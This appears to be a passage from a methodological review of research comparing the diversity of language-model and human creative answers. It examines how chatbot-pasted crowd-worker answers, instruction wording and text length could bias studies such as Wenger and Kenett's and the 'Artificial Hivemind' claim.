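3. What did the researchers do about model use? Many papers report attention checks, a minimum completion time and a minimum approval rate. These catch careless workers and simple bots, but a person who pastes from a chatbot can pass all of them. Paste logs, a request not to use AI and a direct question at the end are more relevant. If a paper mentions none of these, the reader has to borrow a contamination share from a study with a similar task on the same platform.

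4. Which answers did they exclude, and why? Excluding people for pasting or for extreme speed is unlikely to distort diversity much. Excluding answers for generic wording or for resembling other answers can raise the human score even if nobody pasted anything.

5. What did they measure, and did people and models get the same task? The score should compare answers from different people, the answers should be about equally long, and the instructions should match.

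6. Which way would any remaining pasted answers push the result?

Papers on creativity often report how far apart the words within a single answer are, which is easy to mistake for output diversity. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues asked 8,914 people for ten unrelated words and used the distance between each person's words as a measure of creativity. In Wenger and Kenett's study, models scored higher than people on this measure (0.801 to 0.753), but the models' lists were more alike than people's lists were.

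*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models beat the average score of 100,000 people on the same test. Each score measures a single list, so a model that gave the same excellent list every time would also beat the average person, even though its output diversity would be zero.

Vocabulary measures also need to be checked for the effect of text length. *Subcategory vs category fluency* compares people with a simulation by a language model on tasks such as naming foods. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.205 for people and 0.149 for the model. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the gap could reflect a difference in length. Averaged over stretches of 100 words, the ratio was 0.924 for people and 0.831 for the model, so people's vocabulary was still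 more varied when length was held constant.

### Why a finding of parity is more exposed

Answers pasted from a language model usually make people look less varied than they are. If a paper reports that models are less diverse than people, removing the pasted answers would normally widen the gap, so the conclusion would still hold. A finding that models are as diverse as people might not hold, because removing the pasted answers could reveal a gap.

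Suppose a paper reports a diversity score of 0.70 for both people and a model. If 30% of the human answers were pasted and those were 0.45 apart on average, the mixture formula gives a score of 0.725 for the typed answers alone, assuming that typed answers are as far from pasted ones as from each other. If typed and pasted answers are somewhat closer than that (a cosine of 0.80 between their average embeddings), the typed answers would score about 0.745. In both cases, people are more diverse than the model, and the pasted answers create the apparent tie. Pasted answers could also explain a finding that models are more diverse than people, especially if the difference is small.

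A study may also find no statistically significant difference between human and model diversity because it has too few people or prompts to measure the difference precisely. A paper that claims parity should report an interval for the difference that is narrow enough to rule out a gap that would matter.

A finding that models are less diverse can still be exaggerated. Pasted answers raise the human diversity score when they differ enough from the typed ones, and so does a filter that removes similar answers. The comparison may also favour people for reasons unrelated to contamination, for example if the researchers asked only the people to be creative.

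### Wenger and Kenett's comparison

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026. The January 2025 preprint describes the human sample in detail. Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 Prolific workers with approval ratings above 95 and paid them $15 an hour. They removed 12 as suspected bots for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks. The remaining 102 people listed creative uses for five objects, wrote chains of associated words from five starting words, and named ten unrelated words.

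Wenger and Kenett tested 22 models, but their main comparison uses only seven, one from each developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. Seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt, so the models' averages are based on little data, particularly for the task of listing ten unrelated words, which had only one prompt.

| Test | People | Models | Difference | Typed-to-pasted distance needed to create the whole difference |
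|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.738 | 0.459 | 0.279 | 1.02 |
| Chain of word associations | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.301 | 1.14 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 | 0.154 | 0.97 |

The preprint gives no collection date for the human answers. The models date from 2024, so people probably answered around then, well after ChatGPT's release. Wenger and Kenett acknowledge that some participants may have used a language model. They relied on Prolific's screening and attention checks and read through the answers, but the preprint mentions no paste log, detector or question about chatbot use. The five-minute minimum probably caught few chatbot users, since suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey were no faster than other respondents.

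The format of the tests may have discouraged pasting more than the checks did. Participants entered their uses and words in up to about 160 separate blanks, and typing a single word into a blank takes less effort than copying it from a chatbot. The share of pasted answers was therefore probably below the roughly 30% in the 2023 summarisation study on Prolific, though workers could still have retyped a chatbot's list.

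None of the 12 exclusions depended on how similar or generic the answers were, so the filtering is unlikely to have inflated the human diversity score. Any remaining pasted answers would probably have lowered that score, which makes the main finding conservative.

Suppose typed answers and pasted answers were each only as varied as the models' answers. Pasted answers could then have created the whole difference only if they were very far from typed ones. The last column of the table gives the distance that the mixture formula requires when half of the answers are pasted, the share at which the required distance is smallest. Two texts with a distance of 1 have essentially nothing in common. Two lists of uses for the same fork are very unlikely to be that far apart on average, so pasted answers can't plausibly explain the finding.

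The wording of the instructions may also exaggerate the difference. Wenger and Kenett asked people for "creative uses" of each object but asked the models only for "uses". When they gave the models a standing instruction to be creative and imaginative, the distance between the models' answers rose from 0.459 to 0.503, so the missing word could account for about a sixth of the difference between people and models. But an instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so part of the increase may have come from changing the instruction, regardless of its content. No instruction raised the distance above 0.576.

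Text length may also affect the results, because longer texts can have more similar embeddings. In the word-association test, people wrote up to 20 words, while the models had to write at least 22. For creative uses, Wenger and Kenett adjusted the models' instructions until each use was about as long as a person's. However, each embedding covers a whole list, so a person who stopped after four uses still produced a shorter text than a model that gave ten. The test with ten unrelated words avoids this problem, and people still scored higher on it.

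The mismatch in wording makes the models look less varied relative to people, while pasted answers probably have the opposite effect. For creative uses, the two errors could be similar in size and partly cancel. The study is therefore good evidence that these models gave less varied answers than people on short verbal tests, but its ratio of model to human diversity is approximate.

### The check against older answers

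Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants with people in public datasets from earlier creativity studies. The datasets had answers from 92 people for creative uses, 146 for word associations and 141 for unrelated words. According to the preprint, the earlier researchers ran their tests in person before the rise of language models, so the answers should contain almost no model text.

The preprint contradicts itself. Its summary of the check says the new answers were at least as varied as the old ones on creative uses and word associations. In the detailed results, they were slightly more varied on word associations and unrelated words but slightly less varied on creative uses. The detailed version is more likely to be right because it appears in both the text and a figure caption, and the signs of the three test statistics agree with it.

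This matters because most of the calculations above rely on the creative uses test. If the detailed version is right, the older, cleaner answers were more varied on that test, as one would expect if workers pasted some of the newer ones from a chatbot. On the other two tests, the older answers were less varied. Workers might have used a chatbot only for creative uses, which take more thought than single words, but the two groups of people could also have differed for reasons unrelated to AI.

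The check can rule out very heavy contamination more confidently than light contamination. The estimates here assume that the clean score for word associations is 0.835 and that typed answers are no further from pasted ones than from each other. Contamination of 84%, as in Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample, would have lowered the score to about 0.62 or less, an obvious drop. Contamination of 30% would have lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.09, and contamination of 9% by less than 0.03. Two groups of people recruited in different ways could easily differ by these smaller amounts without any pasting.

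The statistical tests don't help distinguish these possibilities. They treat every pair of answers as independent evidence, so even a trivial difference would look highly significant. The test for word associations has 366,689 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the data contain, but the two samples had only 248 people in total.

Individual answers were more original in the older studies than in Wenger and Kenett's, on all three tests. The models outscored Wenger and Kenett's participants on creative uses and unrelated words, so widespread pasting should have raised the participants' scores on those two tests. Their lower scores relative to the older groups count against heavy pasting, but only weakly, because the older groups may have been more motivated.

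The check compares people only with other people. A more direct test would compare the models with the older human answers. If the detailed results are right, this would widen the gap in diversity between people and models on the creative uses test. It would narrow the gap on the other two tests, but Wenger and Kenett describe the differences between the human groups as slight, so people's answers would very probably still be more diverse. They also mention the risk that the models may have seen the public datasets during training.

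### The Artificial Hivemind and its missing baseline

Some prominent claims about model diversity don't rest on human answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models are turning into an "Artificial Hivemind", in which each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They described this sameness as a long-term risk to human creativity.

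Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Answers that crowd workers pasted from language models therefore can't have distorted the similarity scores. Without a human baseline, though, the scores can't show that models are less varied than people, and the warning about human creativity depends on that claim.

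Jiang and colleagues did have a different reference point, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Those answers share neither topic nor format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike. Jiang and colleagues shared answers from 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who looked for a more demanding comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the answers' embeddings and by having a language model label the text.

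| Pairs of model answers | Median cosine similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | About 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | Above 0.8 | 61.2% |

Jiang and colleagues treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. By that standard, between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas would count as converging. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. (The 61.2% comes from a run with a sampling method that its developers had promoted as increasing variety. The figure for ordinary sampling was at least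 as high.)

The more demanding comparison also uses only model answers, which is a weakness. If models share a writing style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the comparison requires too much similarity before it counts answers as converging, so it misses some real convergence. Answers in the same style on unrelated topics were no more alike than other unrelated answers, but style could have more effect when the topic is the same. Human answers to the same prompts would show how large that effect is.

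Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the description of the time metaphors. Of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. Of 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90.2% used a river, while weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones. This corrects the claim of two clusters but gives little reason to think the models are diverse. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind claim, because it had the most similar answers within each model among 12 topics.

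A river is an old and common human metaphor for time, so a group of people might also choose it very often. Schaeffer and colleagues say the most valuable follow-up experiment would be to collect a matched set of human answers. They ran a small pilot that crowdsourced answers to three prompts, but they suspected that models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

Using the pilot anyway could have made the difference between people and models look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of people writing unaided would choose a river. If 60% of the submissions were pasted and 80.5% of those used a river, the measured human share would be 64%. If 30% were pasted, it would be 52%.

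Removing the river metaphors that looked pasted could also remove some that people wrote themselves, which would overstate human diversity. Responses from a supervised session, or archived responses to the same prompt, would be a better source than the filtered pilot data.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements is missing the same comparison. For each prompt, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that these came from about eight of the 25 models. All 50 would come from one model if the models had nothing in common, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. It is hard to say whether eight is high without the same figure for 25 sources known to be diverse.

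### Other comparisons

The comparisons below handle the risk of model text in different ways.

| Comparison | Human answers | Protection against model text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) | Open-ended survey answers from three earlier studies | People answered before ChatGPT's release | Models less diverse |
| *NoveltyBench* (2025) | Eight researchers' own answers | The researchers wrote the answers themselves | Three models roughly matched the researchers when repeatedly asked for a different answer |
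| Azad and Baten (2026), stories only | 87 stories from Reddit | The archive dates from 2018 | All three models less diverse |
| Dong and Yakura (2026) | Metaphors from Prolific participants without AI | The survey ended the session of anyone who switched tabs twice | Models less diverse |

The two archive comparisons are the least likely to include answers pasted from chatbots, and both found that models' output was less diverse than people's. The same finding in newer samples is therefore harder to attribute to something unusual about crowd workers who use chatbots, though the archives have the limits described earlier.

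Dong and Yakura's rule would not have stopped someone from using a chatbot on a phone. But any chatbot answers would probably have made the unaided group's answers more alike, and the models' answers were still less diverse. The baseline can therefore support that conclusion even if it includes some chatbot answers.

The weak point of *NoveltyBench*'s finding that models matched human diversity is its small human sample of eight colleagues, not answers pasted from a language model. The finding also doesn't show how varied the answers would be across different users' conversations, because the models could see their own earlier answers.

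Models run at a high temperature can also score above people, as Gemini 2.5 did on word association. But when the score measures how evenly answers spread over different words, irrelevant words can raise it as much as imaginative ones. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett also tried higher temperatures in the published study, and that the models' answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish.

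Rewording the prompt can cause a similar problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any one idea also rose from 20% to at least 39%. A paper that claims parity after changing the temperature or the prompt should therefore count distinct ideas as well as measure distances, and should remove irrelevant answers from people and models by the same rule.
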